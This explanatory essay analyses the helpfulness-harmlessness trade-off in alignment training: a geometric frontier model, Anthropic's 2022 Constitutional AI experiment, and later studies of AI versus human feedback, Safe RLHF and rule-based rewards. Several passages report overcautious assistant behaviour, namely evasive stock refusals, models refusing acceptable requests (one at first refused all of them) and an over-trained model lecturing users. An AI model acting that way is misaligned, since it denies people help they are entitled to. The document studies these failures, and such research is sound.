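Young (2026), in *What Is the Alignment Tax?*, derives a frontier from the geometry of a model's internal representations. When a model processes text, its internal state at any layer is a list of numbers, which can be treated as a point in a space with many dimensions. Young assumes safety and capability each correspond to a direction in this space. Alignment training shifts the point, and the gain on each goal is the distance the point moves in that goal's direction. The length of the shift can't exceed a budget $B$, the limit on how far training may change the model.

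Any movement at right angles to both directions uses up budget without helping either goal, so the best shifts lie in the plane of the two directions. If $\alpha$ is the angle between them, $\Delta_C$ the change in capability and $\Delta_S$ the largest safety gain available with it, then

$$\Delta_S = \Delta_C\cos\alpha + \sin\alpha\sqrt{B^2-\Delta_C^2}$$

This curve is part of an ellipse. Young shows that the same equation holds for two safety goals, such as harmlessness and helpfulness, while some capability stays fixed. The angle is then the one between the two goals after removing what each shares with that capability.

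Take a budget of 1 and an angle of 120 degrees. Putting the whole budget into helpfulness gains 1 unit of helpfulness and loses 0.5 units of harmlessness. The largest equal gain is $B\cos(\alpha/2)$, or 0.5 on each axis. The frontier can move outward from there in two different ways:

| Budget | Angle | Largest equal gain | Whole budget on helpfulness |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 120° | +0.5 on each | +1 helpfulness, −0.5 harmlessness |
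| 1.41 | 120° | +0.71 on each | +1.41 helpfulness, −0.71 harmlessness |
| 1 | 90° | +0.71 on each | +1 helpfulness, no change in harmlessness |

A larger budget and a better angle can produce the same balanced model, so we have to look at the extremes to tell which one changed. A larger budget leaves the conflict as severe as before, and the most helpful model loses even more harmlessness. If the angle improves to 90 degrees, the most helpful model loses none.

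A larger budget usually means training for longer or with a weaker penalty on change. For small changes, Young's budget is proportional to the square root of $D_{\text{KL}}$, the measure of drift in the RLHF objective, so doubling the budget means quadrupling the drift. In the April 2022 study, Bai and colleagues found that reward rose roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{D_{\text{KL}}}$ for much of training. Young's equation predicts this for a single goal, but the finding gives no information about the angle between two goals. Their penalty was so weak that the length of training must have largely determined the budget. Extra gains from longer training would require more compute, so they wouldn't count as a shift at fixed compute.

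The frontier would shift if the harmlessness direction pointed less directly away from helpfulness, because the same budget would then produce more of both. This could happen if raters stopped rewarding evasion, so that the harmlessness data no longer favoured unhelpful replies. Wider networks might also help, because Young expects unrelated features to overlap less when the network has more dimensions. Overlap that comes from the task would remain. In chemistry, for example, legitimate and dangerous uses can require the same knowledge.

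Some of Young's interpretations don't fit the equation. At an angle of zero, the equation gives $\Delta_S = \Delta_C$, so both goals improve together, but the paper describes this case as an unavoidable trade-off. The goals conflict, meaning that pushing one as far as possible harms the other, only when the angle is above 90 degrees. The paper's "alignment tax rate" for a single capability is $\cos^2\alpha$, which is 0.25 at both 60 and 120 degrees, although the two goals help each other at 60 and conflict at 120.

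Young also argues that keeping a capability fixed can improve the trade-off when helpfulness and harmlessness change that capability in opposite directions. The improvement appears only because the calculation rescales the gains. Suppose the goals are 120 degrees apart and overlap with the capability by 0.5 and −0.5. Fixing the capability reduces the angle to about 109 degrees and raises the largest equal gain from 0.50 to 0.58 in Young's units. But each unit is now 13 percent smaller, so the gain is still 0.50 in the original units. A constraint only removes options, so it can't move the frontier outward.

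The theory depends on linear representations, meaning that a concept such as harmlessness behaves like a single direction. Young cites evidence for this in simple cases such as refusal, but acknowledges that finer distinctions, such as whether a chemistry question is for homework or synthesis, may need more dimensions. The equation also describes only small changes, because the directions may rotate as training continues. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* presents a training method that allows for this by periodically recalculating the directions it tries to protect.

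Young's analysis also represents training as a single average shift, although a real network can shift differently on different prompts. A perfect router does this, so it could get the full gain on both axes when the equation allows only a compromise. The paper contains no new experiments. Young shows that several earlier results fit the geometry but doesn't count them as evidence, since they would fit any theory in which the trade-off varies smoothly from full conflict to independence.

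## The 2022 Constitutional AI experiment

Anthropic compared chat assistants it had trained in four ways, the largest with 52 billion parameters. Helpful-only RLHF based its reward only on human preferences about helpfulness. HH RLHF added human preferences about harmlessness. SL-CAI was a pretrained model fine-tuned on answers that an AI had revised to remove harm. RL-CAI was SL-CAI trained further with reinforcement learning, using AI preferences about harmlessness and human preferences about helpfulness.

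### Critique, revision and supervised training

Bai and colleagues began with the helpful-only model, which follows instructions well, including harmful ones. They gave it 182,831 prompts designed to provoke harmful answers. Crowdworkers had written 42,496 of these in earlier red-teaming, and a pretrained model had written the rest in imitation. The model answered each prompt, criticised its answer under one principle, and then rewrote it. The researchers repeated the critique and revision four times per prompt, each time drawing one of 16 principles at random. Some principles cover harm in general, and others cover narrower concerns, such as whether an answer suits young children. The model sometimes wrote a critique instead of a revision, so the researchers added worked examples to the prompt.

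One of the paper's examples starts with a request for advice on stealing from a grocery store. The first answer recommended going during busy hours and taking small items. The first revision advised against theft and suggested food banks. Later rounds achieved much less. One critique called the revised answer perfect, and the next said wrongly that it failed to mention that theft is illegal. The last critique objected that the emphasis on illegality might be too intense for young children. Bai and colleagues found that critiques were often inaccurate, but that the first revision usually removed most of the harm.

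The critiques may not have been needed. When the researchers skipped them and asked directly for a rewrite, the largest model's revisions scored almost as well for harmlessness, though smaller models did benefit from the critiques. Using more principles didn't raise the scores either, but the researchers kept all 16 because they made the revisions more varied, which helps the later reinforcement learning. Each extra round of revision raised the score from a preference model trained on harmlessness choices and lowered the score from one trained on helpfulness choices, so revision alone traded helpfulness for harmlessness.

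To make SL-CAI, the researchers fine-tuned a pretrained model for one pass over about 731,000 revised answers from all four rounds. They mixed in about 271,000 answers that the helpful-only model had given to ordinary requests, to keep the new model helpful.

### Turning AI choices into a reward

SL-CAI then wrote two answers to each provoking prompt, and a pretrained language model judged which answer better fitted a principle chosen at random from a separate set of 16. Bai and colleagues recorded the probabilities that the judge gave to "A" and "B", instead of just its choice, and used them to calculate a soft label. If the judge gave 0.30 to A and 0.10 to B, with the remaining probability on other words, the soft label for A would be 0.30/(0.30 + 0.10) = 0.75. A hard label would be 1 for the preferred answer and 0 for the other.

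The difference matters because the preference model learns how far apart to score the two answers. With the usual training loss, the best score difference for a label $p$, converted to Elo points, is

$$\Delta E = 400\,\log_{10}\frac{p}{1-p}$$

A label of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 191 points, and a label of 0.99 to 798 points. No finite gap matches a hard label, so training keeps pushing the two scores apart. Soft labels worked much better than hard ones, and the researchers suspected this was because the judge's probabilities fairly accurately reflected how often it was right.

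In a variant of RL-CAI, the judge wrote out its reasoning before choosing, a technique called chain of thought. The judge in this variant was the helpful-only model, which reasoned better in writing than the pretrained one. On 438 test comparisons written by Anthropic's researchers, chain of thought made large judges considerably more accurate. Even so, Bai and colleagues expected that judges would need more than 52 billion parameters to compete with a preference model trained on human choices.

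Reasoning also made the judge overconfident. Its argument usually ended firmly in favor of one answer, so the probabilities were close to 0 or 1. The researchers therefore clamped them, replacing any value outside a chosen range with the nearest end of that range. Clamping to 20–80 percent helped slightly, and they settled on 40–60 percent, which helped more. Without clamping, the assistants learned to give more extreme responses. A 60 percent target corresponds to a gap of only 70 Elo points between the two answers, compared with 241 at 80 percent, so the preference model learned to score the more harmless answer only slightly higher, however bad the other one was. The human choices about helpfulness were still hard labels (0 or 1), so clamping probably reduced the influence of harmlessness on the reward, much as giving it a lower weight would have.

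The preference model for RL-CAI was trained on 182,831 AI comparisons for harmlessness and 135,296 human comparisons for helpfulness, so AI comparisons made up 57 percent of the total. The final stage was ordinary reinforcement learning that started from SL-CAI and used the preference model's score as the reward.

### How the crowdworkers rated the models

The paper's main graph plots harmlessness against helpfulness for successive snapshots of the largest models. The two RLHF runs show a trade-off, and the RL-CAI runs lie above them. Bai and colleagues present the ratings only as graphs and omit the error bars from this one for clarity. *Toward Safer, More Helpful Models*, a summary on the website of the education company DeepLearning.AI, gives rounded readings for three models. RL-CAI scores about 110 on helpfulness and 120 on harmlessness, HH RLHF about 100 and 0, and helpful-only RLHF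 about 145 and −50.

| Comparison | Helpfulness gap (win rate) | Harmlessness gap (win rate) |
|---|---|---|
| RL-CAI against HH RLHF | +10 (51%) | +120 (67%) |
| RL-CAI against helpful-only RLHF | −35 (45%) | +170 (73%) |
| HH RLHF against helpful-only RLHF | −45 (44%) | +50 (57%) |

These gaps are rough. If each reading could be off by 10 points, that error combined with the sampling error estimated earlier gives a margin of about 36 points on a helpfulness gap and 40 on a harmlessness gap, assuming all comparisons were independent. If each conversation carried only as much information as one comparison, the margins would be about 67 and 75. The summary also doesn't specify which snapshots were used or whether the RL-CAI model is the one with chain of thought.

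RL-CAI's 120-point lead over HH RLHF on harmlessness is well outside even the wider margin. Its 10-point lead on helpfulness could easily be due to chance, so the two models appear about equally helpful.

RL-CAI was much more harmless than helpful-only RLHF, but probably somewhat less helpful. The helpfulness ratings came from conversations in which crowdworkers asked for ordinary help, so giving more help with harmful prompts seems unlikely to be the main reason the helpful-only model was rated more helpful, although the summary suggests this explanation.

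SL-CAI was less helpful and more harmful than HH RLHF, so supervised training on revised answers wasn't enough to beat it. The summary gives no scores for SL-CAI, but the scores it does give seem to set SL-CAI at zero for both helpfulness and harmlessness, as one of the paper's graphs does. If so, reinforcement learning added about 110 points of helpfulness and 120 of harmlessness.

With chain of thought, RL-CAI seemed slightly more harmless and slightly less helpful than without it. If the difference is real, it trades some helpfulness for harmlessness. Making the judge more accurate evidently didn't produce an assistant that was better on both, though the two variants also differed in which model did the judging and how the researchers treated its labels.

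### "Less harmful" and "both more helpful and more harmless"

Bai and colleagues make a cautious claim in the main graph's caption. They also write that the RL-CAI models did well on harmlessness "without a great cost to their helpfulness", which allows for some loss of helpfulness, and that the human labels behind the competing models were "previously collected". But the graph itself has the words "Pareto Improvement" next to the constitutional models.

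The stronger claim, in the caption of Anthropic's April 2023 memo, is a comparison with "standard RLHF". If that means HH RLHF, the helpfulness claim depends on a gap of around 10 points, far too small for these data to establish. If it includes helpful-only RLHF, the claim is probably false. The evidence better supports the memo's main text, which describes more harmless models "with minimal impact on helpfulness". A model that is as helpful as another and more harmless is a Pareto improvement over it, so the label on the graph is defensible for HH RLHF, although the caption goes too far.

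### From the graph to a frontier shift

A Pareto improvement over one HH RLHF model is weaker than a shift of the frontier, because HH RLHF might have had better settings. To get from the graph to a frontier shift, one needs these premises:

- The ratings put the models in the right order on each axis.
- The raters applied a standard of harmlessness that the old method had a fair chance to learn.
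- The models being compared had the same pretraining and the same resources, apart from the change of method.
- The plotted RLHF snapshots come close to the best that the old method could do.

The harmlessness ranking looks reliable, since the same group of workers rated all the models under the same instructions and the gap is large. The other premises are more doubtful.

### Raters who penalised evasion

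Crowdworkers were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless replies, which put HH RLHF at a disadvantage. Its preference model was trained on the older data, so it probably rewarded the evasive replies that the new raters marked down, as Bai and colleagues acknowledge.

This could account for the whole harmlessness gap. Suppose RL-CAI and HH RLHF never differ in how harmful they are, but in some share $e$ of comparisons HH RLHF is evasive and RL-CAI isn't. If the raters always follow the instruction and split evenly otherwise, RL-CAI wins $e + (1-e)/2$ of the time. A 120-point lead corresponds to a win rate of 67 percent, which requires $e$ to be about one third. The paper's appendix prints replies from HH RLHF and from RL-CAI with chain of thought to a series of sensitive questions. On the first ten, HH RLHF gives a stock refusal five times and RL-CAI never does. These replies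 make one third plausible, though the questions aren't a sample of the test conversations.

Changes in the ratings during training also support this explanation. HH RLHF's harmlessness rating fell in the later stages, and Bai and colleagues suspected that the model was becoming more evasive. They checked this against an absolute harm score from 0 to 4. In earlier red-teaming, crowdworkers had used this scale to rate how successfully they got a model to say something harmful, and the researchers had trained a language model to predict those ratings. They applied it to 256 replies to each of 64 hand-picked prompts. By this measure, HH RLHF and both versions of RL-CAI became steadily less harmful during training, while helpful-only RLHF became more harmful. HH RLHF's harm score therefore improved while crowdworkers rated it lower, as one would expect if its replies were getting safer and more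 evasive.

Bai and colleagues warn that workers may have used the harm scale differently, and taking 256 replies per prompt doesn't make the 64 prompts more representative. But the scores support the view that RL-CAI became less harmful in a sense that doesn't depend on the instruction about evasion. They give weaker support for the view that it became less harmful than HH RLHF, and Bai and colleagues don't use them to claim this. When they introduce the sample replies in the appendix, they describe RL-CAI with chain of thought as "similarly harmless but significantly less evasive" than HH RLHF.

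One aim of "Constitutional AI: Harmlessness from AI Feedback" was to reduce evasiveness. The paper argues that a refusal with reasons is more transparent and more compatible with being helpful than an evasive one. A developer who agrees can reasonably count the reduction in evasiveness as a gain, as the raters were instructed to do.

The remaining objection is that the baseline, HH RLHF, had a known and possibly fixable defect. In April, Bai and colleagues had already traced the evasiveness to their data collection and planned to gather new comparisons in which workers would pick the best reply instead of the most harmful one. HH RLHF in the Constitutional AI paper still used the old comparisons.

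The written principles also gave the AI judge a different standard from the one the human labellers had used. Three of the 16 principles for comparing answers list helpfulness among their criteria, and two favour the one that "answers" the person in a friendlier or more thoughtful way. A bare refusal would tend to lose under any of these. Crowdworkers could have applied the same principles, so the experiment changed the judge and the standard at once.

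The human comparisons also came from different workers than the final tests did. Workers on MTurk and Upwork made the comparisons, and workers from Surge AI did the tests. Both methods used the first group's choices about helpfulness, but only HH RLHF used their choices about harmlessness. If the two groups disagreed about what was harmful, only HH RLHF would be at a disadvantage. The harmlessness task may also have been hard to do well. In the April study's early attempts at a similar task, workers sometimes got confused when they had to provoke harmful replies and also pick the least harmful one. Such confusion adds noise, which would make the measured gaps too small.

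### Different starting points and different data

Bai and colleagues trained all the models from the same improved series of pretrained models and used the same reinforcement learning hyperparameters (settings such as the learning rate) as in the April study. Every run used the same prompts, about 674,000 designed to provoke harm and 610,000 ordinary requests, so RL-CAI's advantage didn't come from training on a more suitable set of prompts.

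The two RLHF runs started from a plain pretrained model, while RL-CAI started from SL-CAI, which had already learned from hundreds of thousands of revised answers and many more answers from the finished helpful-only model. Reinforcement learning can only strengthen replies that a model at least sometimes gives. SL-CAI already explained its refusals, whereas a plain pretrained model may rarely have done so. The researchers included the supervised stage partly for this reason, expecting it to reduce the need for exploration. Starting from SL-CAI also meant that RL-CAI had more training in total, which any comparison at equal compute should include.

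More reinforcement learning would probably not have closed the gap, because HH RLHF's harmlessness rating was already falling. SL-CAI also didn't start out ahead of the finished HH RLHF model on either axis. But these facts don't show how HH RLHF would have turned out if it had also started from SL-CAI. Its preference model might have strengthened the explained refusals or trained them away. The paper gives slight evidence on this point, since a preference model trained on both kinds of human choices scored the revised answers higher than the harmful originals. The paper doesn't report whether that model also scored them higher than "I can't answer that".

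The amount of harmlessness data may have differed as well. Bai and colleagues don't report how many human harmlessness comparisons HH RLHF used, but the data dates from around the time of the April study, which had about 44,000. If the number was similar, RL-CAI's preference model was trained on about four times as many. In the April study, accuracy rose steadily with the logarithm of the amount of data, so quadrupling it should help somewhat. Producing so many labels cheaply is an advantage of AI feedback, but it is separate from making better judgements.

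### One run for each method

Each curve on the main graph follows a single training run, and a full frontier would need many runs with different balances between helpfulness and harmlessness. Bai and colleagues had varied the balance systematically in April, but only for preference models. They had also found that training on a larger share of ordinary requests made the assistants less overcautious. In the Constitutional AI experiment, 53 percent of the prompts were attempts to provoke harm. Training HH RLHF on the same prompts was a sound control, but it ruled out a larger share of ordinary requests, the one remedy the team already knew to be partly effective.

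Bai and colleagues tuned the new method by trying hard, soft and clamped labels, comparing a single principle with a mixture, and rewriting some principles to discourage accusatory replies. Such tuning is normal when developing a method, but it makes the comparison less even.

A straight line between the two old models, at (100, 0) and (145, −50) for helpfulness and harmlessness, passes through a harmlessness of about −11 where helpfulness is 110. RL-CAI has a harmlessness of 120 at that point, so a well-tuned HH RLHF model would need about 130 more points than the line gives to match it. A perfect router between the two old models would reach only (145, 0), because combining them can't produce a harmlessness rating higher than that of the better one.

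The two old models lost points for different reasons. Helpful-only RLHF complied with harmful requests, and HH RLHF evaded them. A model trained with an intermediate balance might do less of both and score higher than either. A 130-point improvement from tuning alone seems like a lot to expect, especially since the old data had few examples of well-explained refusals. But nobody tested this in the experiment, so the old frontier is only partly known.

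### What over-training does to the comparison

RL-CAI could also be over-trained. Asked whether white people are superior to other races, one such model firmly rejected the idea, then told the user "You are valued and worthy exactly as you are" and offered to listen. The replies in the appendix have a similar tendency. Asked "Can you trust Asians?", RL-CAI with chain of thought objected to the stereotype, urged the user to become an equal opportunity employer and recommended therapy if the user was struggling. HH RLHF declined to respond. RL-CAI's answer isn't evasive, but it lectures a user who had revealed almost nothing about themselves.

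In its May 2023 post, Anthropic admitted that models trained this way sometimes became "judgmental or annoying" and said it had added principles to encourage proportionate responses. Some of these principles were already in the list used in the 2022 experiment. Bai and colleagues thought such wording had improved the replies, but they based this on reading samples and give no measurements.

A developer can avoid over-training by stopping earlier and using a better snapshot, so over-training alone isn't evidence against a frontier shift. But it makes the harmlessness rating harder to interpret. Because raters were told to prefer engagement, a scolding reply can beat a stock refusal and count as a full win in the Elo score. The score doesn't show whether users would tolerate the scolding. Helpfulness ratings come from ordinary requests, so they wouldn't show this either if the model scolds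 mainly when provoked.

### The claim that survives

Of the models Anthropic tested at about HH RLHF's level of helpfulness, RL-CAI was the best for anyone who wants a model to avoid harm and explain its refusals. The harmlessness gap is large enough to be hard to dismiss as chance, and no mixture of the older models would have matched RL-CAI. It is reasonable to say that RL-CAI shifted part of the measured frontier, but not the most helpful end, where helpful-only RLHF probably remained ahead.

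It is much less certain that RL-CAI caused less harm than HH RLHF, because the raters may just have preferred the way it refused. The graph also can't separate the effect of AI judges from the effects of a new standard, a supervised stage and possibly more data. The most informative missing run would start from SL-CAI and use the same number of comparisons, made afresh by humans under the same principles. If that model matched RL-CAI, the improvement would be real but wouldn't require AI judgement.

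## Whether AI feedback causes the improvement

At least four differences in training or testing could explain why RL-CAI scored better than HH RLHF. An AI might label replies more accurately or consistently than crowdworkers do. A written standard might help whoever applies it, human or AI. Separating helpfulness and harmlessness during labelling and training might reduce the conflict between them. Finally, raters who penalise evasion might prefer the way RL-CAI refuses, even if the model is no safer. Later studies have varied all four, but seldom one at a time.

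### The same replies with human or AI labels

In *RLAIF vs. RLHF*, Lee, Phatale and colleagues at Google (2023) came closest to testing the labeller alone. They trained two preference models on the same existing pairs of replies, one using the original human choices and the other using choices made by PaLM 2 Large, a Google language model. Each preference model then supplied the reward for training a copy of a much smaller model, PaLM 2 Extra-Small.

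They did this separately for summarising Reddit posts, for helpful dialogue and for harmless dialogue. The dialogue pairs came from Anthropic's April 2022 data, so the human harmlessness labels were the ones from red-teaming. People then judged the finished models:

| Task | Measure | Human labels | AI labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Summaries | Win rate against the starting model | 73% | 71% |
| Helpful dialogue | Win rate against the starting model | 64% | 63% |
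| Harmless dialogue | Share of replies judged harmless | 76% | 88% |

In direct comparisons on helpful dialogue, the AI-labelled model won 52 percent of the time, a lead of 14 Elo points that isn't statistically significant. On harmless dialogue, AI labels cut the share of harmful replies from 24 to 12 percent. Adjusting for reply length makes the gap slightly larger.

A penalty on evasion can't explain this gap, because the raters marked each reply as harmless or harmful on its own, and a bare refusal presumably counted as harmless. If so, a model could have scored close to 100 percent by refusing everything. Lee and colleagues trained a separate model for each task and didn't measure the harmlessness model's helpfulness. The AI labels may therefore have improved harmlessness at the expense of helpfulness, so the experiment can't show a gain on both.

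The AI-labelled preference models were also worse at predicting human choices that neither model had seen in training. On harmlessness they were right 69.7 percent of the time, against 72.1 percent for the human-labelled model, and on helpfulness 67.8 against 76.0 percent. It may seem odd that labels which match people less well can produce a model that people judge to be safer. One explanation is that many of the human labels were wrong. Suppose each pair has a correct answer, people choose it with probability $h$, the AI chooses it with probability $a$, and their errors are independent. Then

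$$P(\text{agree}) = ha + (1-h)(1-a)$$

With the best prompt, PaLM 2 Large agreed with the human harmlessness labels 72.1 percent of the time. Assuming the AI and people made errors independently, the AI was right 78 percent of the time if people were right 90 percent of the time, and 94 percent if people were right only 75 percent of the time. The two would be equally accurate at 83 percent. Given how often Anthropic's own researchers disagreed with the crowdworkers, it is quite possible that the AI was more accurate. But people and AI judges probably share some errors, which would make the AI less accurate than these estimates.

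The survey *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) describes AI feedback as replacing the probability that a human prefers a reply with the probability that an AI does. The main questions are then how well the AI matches human judgement and how its biases affect later training. This is a reasonable way to study a cheap substitute for human labellers, but it treats every disagreement with the human labels as the AI's error, when some may be corrections of human mistakes.

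The labeller's size is another possible explanation for Lee and colleagues' harmlessness result. Their labeller was much larger than the model it trained, so some of the gain may have come from passing on a larger model's knowledge. In the 2022 experiment, the largest judges and assistants were the same size. Lee and colleagues tried a labeller of the same size for summaries but not for harmlessness. People preferred the resulting summary model to the starting model 68 percent of the time, which was not significantly different from the 71 percent with the large labeller.

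### One general principle instead of a list

Anthropic's follow-up study kept the AI judge and changed the constitution. Kundu, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Specific versus General Principles for Constitutional AI*, asked whether an AI could judge replies using only the idea of doing what is best for humanity, which they expressed in nine different wordings. They trained three assistants with 175 billion parameters, all from the same partly trained helpful-only model and on the same prompts. Only the preference model differed:

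- The RL-CAI version learned from 97,706 AI comparisons under the 2022 principles and an equal number of human comparisons for helpfulness.
- The mixed version learned from 97,706 AI comparisons under the general principle and the same human comparisons for helpfulness.
- The AI-only version learned from the general-principle comparisons alone.

Crowdworkers rated the mixed version about as helpful as RL-CAI and nearly as harmless. The AI-only version became steadily less helpful as training continued. Both versions used the same general principle, so the loss came from leaving out the human comparisons for helpfulness. Constitutional AI therefore still depends on human feedback for helpfulness, and its helpfulness results are little evidence of what AI feedback can do alone.

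Kundu and colleagues again told crowdworkers to penalise evasion. The AI-only version was as harmless as RL-CAI halfway through training, but its rating later fell as it became evasive. On the absolute harm score from the 2022 experiment, however, the AI-only version was the least harmful of the three assistants and RL-CAI the most harmful. Telling crowdworkers to penalise evasion can therefore reverse a harmlessness ranking. But none of the three learned harmlessness from human labels, so we can't tell from this how much of the 2022 gap came from that instruction.

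The experiments comparing the constitutions differed in more than the principles they used. The general-principle comparisons used questions about traits such as a desire for power, while RL-CAI's used red-teaming prompts. A smaller model wrote the general-principle replies, and the researchers processed the two sets of labels differently. They made a cleaner comparison between two preference models trained on the same questions and replies, with the same judge. One used principles written for five specific traits, and the other used the general principle. The first was slightly better at detecting those traits, and the second was better at detecting ordinary harm, so the wording of the principles affected what the preference models learned.

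Kundu and colleagues report a result that favours AI labels more directly. They tested preference models on 500 pairs of replies for which four crowdworkers had independently agreed on the more harmless one. A model trained on AI labels under the general principle matched the crowdworkers' choice more often than one trained on human choices about helpfulness and harmlessness. Unanimous judgments are less noisy than individual ones, so this fits the idea that an AI can follow a shared human standard more closely than individual crowdworkers do. But the test covered only the preference model, and an assistant trained on its scores could still be evasive, as the AI-only version was.

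Bao, Zheng and colleagues (2024), in *Aligning Large Language Models from Self-Reference AI Feedback with one General Principle*, tried a similar principle with smaller judge models from Meta's Llama 2 family. The judge first answers the user's request, then criticises two other replies using its own answer as a reference, and chooses between them. It repeats this several times with the replies in both orders, and the reply it chooses most often wins.

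With a 13-billion-parameter judge, the resulting preference model matched human choices 78.2 percent of the time on average, compared with 74.5 percent for Bao and colleagues' version of Lee and colleagues' method. With a 70-billion-parameter judge, the figures were 82.2 and 79.5 percent. GPT-4 also tended to prefer the resulting 7-billion-parameter assistant to assistants trained with other kinds of AI feedback, on both helpfulness and harmlessness.

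Every method Bao and colleagues reproduced used AI labels, so their study can't show whether AI labels are better than human ones. The trained assistant also remained less safe than Meta's own chat version of the same model, which they attribute to Meta's extra emphasis on safety. Without the repeated votes, the preference model's agreement with GPT-4 on harmlessness fell from 81.5 to 63.8 percent. That drop is larger than the gap Lee and colleagues found between preference models trained on human and AI labels, which was at most about 8 points, so the procedure an AI uses to judge responses may matter more than whether the judge is an AI or a human.

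### Human labels with the two aims kept apart

Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, improved both scores with human labels. Their crowdworkers first checked each reply against 14 categories of harm and marked it safe or unsafe. They then ranked replies to the same prompt twice, once for helpfulness and once for harmlessness. The first ranking trained a reward model and the second, together with the safety labels, trained a cost model. The assistant then learned to solve

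$$\max_\theta\; J_R(\theta) \quad \text{subject to} \quad J_C(\theta) \le 0$$

where $J_R$ is the average reward for helpfulness, and $J_C$ is the average cost for harm plus a margin that sets how strict the limit is. In practice, the algorithm subtracts $\lambda J_C$ from the reward. It raises $\lambda$ while the replies are too harmful and lowers it once they are within the limit, so training stops chasing harmlessness the developer didn't ask for.

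Dai and colleagues ran the whole process three times, starting from Alpaca-7B, a 7-billion-parameter model trained to follow instructions on 52,000 examples. In human ratings, the third model scored 364 Elo points higher than Alpaca-7B on helpfulness and 238 higher on harmlessness, which correspond to win rates of 89 and 80 percent. In GPT-4's ratings, the gains were 245 and 268 points. The share of harmful replies fell from 53 to 2.5 percent.

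These gains can't be compared with the gaps in the Constitutional AI experiment. Alpaca-7B is a supervised model that gave harmful replies about half the time, so it had a lot of room for improvement in both helpfulness and harmlessness. Beating it doesn't show that Safe RLHF would beat RL-CAI, or even a well-tuned HH RLHF model. The two experiments also used different raters, prompts and comparison models.

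Two further tests help identify the cause. In one, Dai and colleagues used the replies from the first round but asked workers for a single overall preference. Training on these labels made the assistant clearly more helpful but improved its harmlessness much less than Safe RLHF did. Workers agreed with each other on the overall preference 62 percent of the time, compared with 69 percent for helpfulness and 67 percent for safety. Asking two clear questions evidently gave better human labels than asking one vague question. But the single-preference version also lacked the safety labels and the adjustable penalty, so we can't attribute the whole difference to asking separate questions.

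The other test kept the separate reward and cost models but replaced the adjustable penalty with a fixed one, so that the assistant maximised $R-\nu C$. Dai and colleagues tried seven values of $\nu$ from 0.01 to 100. Very low and very high values improved either helpfulness or harmlessness at the expense of the other, and Safe RLHF also beat the intermediate values in GPT-4's evaluations. These seven runs come much closer to tracing a frontier than the single HH RLHF run in 2022, and Safe RLHF got beyond that frontier without changing the source of the labels.

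If training found the true optimum, fixing $\nu$ at the final value of $\lambda$ should usually work equally well. The advantage must therefore come from how the penalty changes during training, or from the search missing a good fixed value between the ones tested. In the second case, a finer search might have closed the gap.

Separating helpfulness from harmlessness can't by itself explain why RL-CAI did better in 2022, because both of Anthropic's methods collected labels for the two aims separately and then combined them in one preference model. But Dai and colleagues' results suggest that training on human labels can work better than it did in HH RLHF.

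### Detailed rules

A principle such as "choose the less harmful reply" leaves the AI to decide what counts as harmful. *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety* (Mu, Helyar and colleagues, 2024) makes this objection to Constitutional AI and describes an alternative developed at OpenAI. The alternative starts with a policy that sorts requests into categories and specifies how to answer each one. When a user asks for criminal advice, the assistant should apologise briefly and decline without judging them, but it should comply when asked to classify hateful text.

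The researchers broke this policy into simple statements, such as "the reply contains an apology" or "the reply is judgmental". A language model estimates the probability that each statement is true of a reply, and these estimates feed into the reward:

$$R_{\text{total}} = R_{\text{help}} + \sum_i w_i\phi_i$$

Here $R_{\text{help}}$ is the score from a preference model trained only on helpfulness, and the $\phi_i$ are the probabilities and some combinations of them. The researchers chose the weights $w_i$ so that replies that follow the policy score higher than those that don't. They needed human labels for only 518 replies, which they used to tune the AI grader's instructions.

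For comparison, Mu and colleagues trained a model on human safety labels under the same policy. The annotators knew the policy well and had labelled similar prompts for several months. For each prompt they rated four replies from 1 to 7, following detailed guidelines. Both models were about the size of GPT-4, though trained on a much reduced mix of data. Members of the research team then judged the replies without knowing which model had written them:

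| Safety training | Replies without unsafe content | Acceptable requests not refused |
|---|---|---|
| None (helpful-only) | 93.6% | 98.1% |
| Human labels | 100% | 84.7% |
| Rule-based rewards | 97.3% | 97.0% |

Of the two safety-trained models, the one trained with human labels was safer, but the one trained with rule-based rewards refused far fewer acceptable requests. Mu and colleagues prefer rule-based rewards based on the F1 score, the harmonic mean of the two percentages, which is 97.1 for rule-based rewards and 91.7 for human labels. But the helpful-only model scores 95.8, so by this measure safety training with human labels was worse than no safety training. On 790 unsafe prompts from real conversations, the helpful-only model gave unsafe replies 31 percent of the time, compared with 4 percent for rule-based rewards and 0.2 percent for human labels. A developer who worried mainly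 about harm could reasonably choose the model trained with human labels.

A variant in the paper's appendix gives a better comparison. Mu and colleagues used smaller models and set the weights by hand so that the rules counted for more. The resulting model was about as safe as the human-labelled model, with 98.6 percent of replies free of unsafe content compared with 99.3 percent, a difference within the margin of error. But it refused 12 percent of acceptable requests, while the human-labelled model refused 25 percent. (Two column headings in the raw results appear to be switched for these models, so these figures follow the order that the paper's text implies.) Rule-based rewards therefore made the assistant more useful at nearly equal safety. The main reservation is that an AI grader scored this test using many of the same statements that had supplied the reward, which gave the rule-based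 model an advantage.

The first version of the human-labelled model refused every acceptable request in the test. The annotators had understood the policy, but only a third of the acceptable prompts in their data came with a refusal as an example of a bad reply, so the data contained three times as many good refusals as bad ones. The preference model therefore learned to give refusals nearly the same score as helpful answers. Mu and colleagues added bad refusals to the data and retrained the model, which produced the version in the table. The main fault was the unbalanced set of replies rather than human judgement, and AI labels on the same set could have had the same effect.

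Rule-based rewards avoid this problem because the AI grader scores each new reply during training. If the assistant starts refusing acceptable requests, the reward falls immediately. Lee and colleagues found a similar benefit on summaries when a language model scored replies directly during training. People preferred the resulting assistant 60 percent of the time over one whose reward came from a preference model trained on labels from a model of the same size. Adjusting for length reduced this to 56 percent. In both cases AI could judge replies as they appeared, which people can hardly do at that scale, so AI feedback has an advantage even if the AI's individual judgements are no better than a person's.

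The rules also improved models whose preference data already included human safety labels. When Mu and colleagues added the rules to the human-labelled preference model, over-refusal fell by 16 percentage points, though safety also fell slightly. When they added the rules to a preference model trained on outdated safety data, over-refusal fell by about 10 points and safety rose by about one point, which is too little to distinguish from chance. AI feedback can evidently complement human feedback by correcting specific faults in the reward.

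### Changing the policy and keeping the AI

OpenAI's later work on safe completions comes close to testing the written standard alone. It builds on deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI used for its reasoning models o1 and o3. According to Yuan and colleagues, developers add a safety policy to a prompt and tell a reasoning model to consult it before answering. A second model, which can also read the policy, filters out unsafe answers. The developers then remove the policy from the prompt and train the assistant on the remaining reasoning and answers, so that it learns to apply the policy from memory. Afterward, they train it further with reinforcement learning.

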